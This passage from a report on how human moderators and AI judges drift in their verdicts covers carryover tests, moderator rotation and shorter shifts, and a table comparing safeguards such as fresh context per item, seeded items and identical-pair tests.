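The operator can compare verdicts on new true claims that follow a repeated falsehood with verdicts on new true claims that follow other kinds of claims. A difference that persists over many items is carryover from the earlier claim.

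Usami and colleagues used this kind of balanced order to keep carryover from distorting their results, but did not measure how large the carryover was. When they repeated an earlier study in the new order, all 816 valid verdicts stayed the same. Each call started without a verdict history, so the result is reassuring about separate calls to a judge but gives little evidence about a judge that keeps its history.

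### Rotation and shorter shifts

Rotating moderators between queues or limiting their hours would reduce each person's exposure. None of the experiments described here tested either measure, so the evidence for them is indirect.

Hassan and Barber's results suggest that rotating moderators protects individuals better than it protects the team. One exposure raised belief about half as much as 27 did. If 27 moderators each saw a hoax once, instead of one moderator seeing it 27 times, the effect on the most exposed person would fall by about half, but 26 more people would be affected to that same degree. Keeping a recurring hoax with a few reviewers who know it is false may be safer than showing it to everyone.

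Time away from a claim should help, since the effect of one exposure fades over weeks. An overnight break, though, removed less than half of the effect. Shorter shifts might also reduce tiredness and distress. But a moderator who moves to a new queue may keep using her old threshold, as the novices did in the blood-cell experiment. Extra seeded items in the first days after a move would show whether she is doing so.

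### Choosing safeguards

No single measure guards against every way drift can happen, and there is little evidence that several of the easiest ones work. The table includes the main safeguards from earlier sections.

| Safeguard | Route it addresses | Strength of evidence | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy focus | Repetition, in people | Good within one session | A little time per item | Fades within days |
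| Correction tied to a claim | Repetition, in people | Large effects, but few estimates | Someone must establish the truth | People may forget it |
| General warning | Repetition, earlier verdicts, social pressure | Weak or mixed | Almost none | Can also block justified changes of mind |
| Fresh context for each item | Runs of verdicts, and text or pressure left from earlier items | Strong, because it removes the cause | More processing per item | Leaves errors in the weights and in the item's own documents |
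| Hiding earlier scores and reviewers' notes | Social pressure, earlier verdicts | Good for the models tested | Loses some useful expert advice | The judge repeats mistakes that a good reviewer had caught |
| Opposing advocate or single critique | One-sided text | Fairly good for people, mixed for models | Extra model calls, and minutes of human time | A weak or long-winded critic misleads the judge |
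| More judges | Errors that judges don't share | Weak against the best single judge | Rises with each judge | Shared errors look like confirmation |
| Removing copies and tracing sources | Repetition, one-sided text | Some for removing copies, little for tracing | Record-keeping | One misleading source is enough, and independent reports may be merged |
| Rotation and shorter shifts | Repetition and tiredness, in people | Indirect | Training and staffing | Exposes more people to each claim |
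| Returning to an earlier version of a model | Training on falsehoods | Limited, from small models | Loses later improvements | Needs a version from before the damage |
| Seeded items | All routes, by detecting their effects | Sound statistics, but no trial on moderators described here | About 1,060 false items per period to detect a rise from 5% to 8% | Reviewers recognise them, or they don't resemble the real queue |
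| Identical-pair and carryover tests | Noise and runs of verdicts, by detecting them | Moderate, from a few models | A few hundred model calls | A judge can pass and still choose badly |
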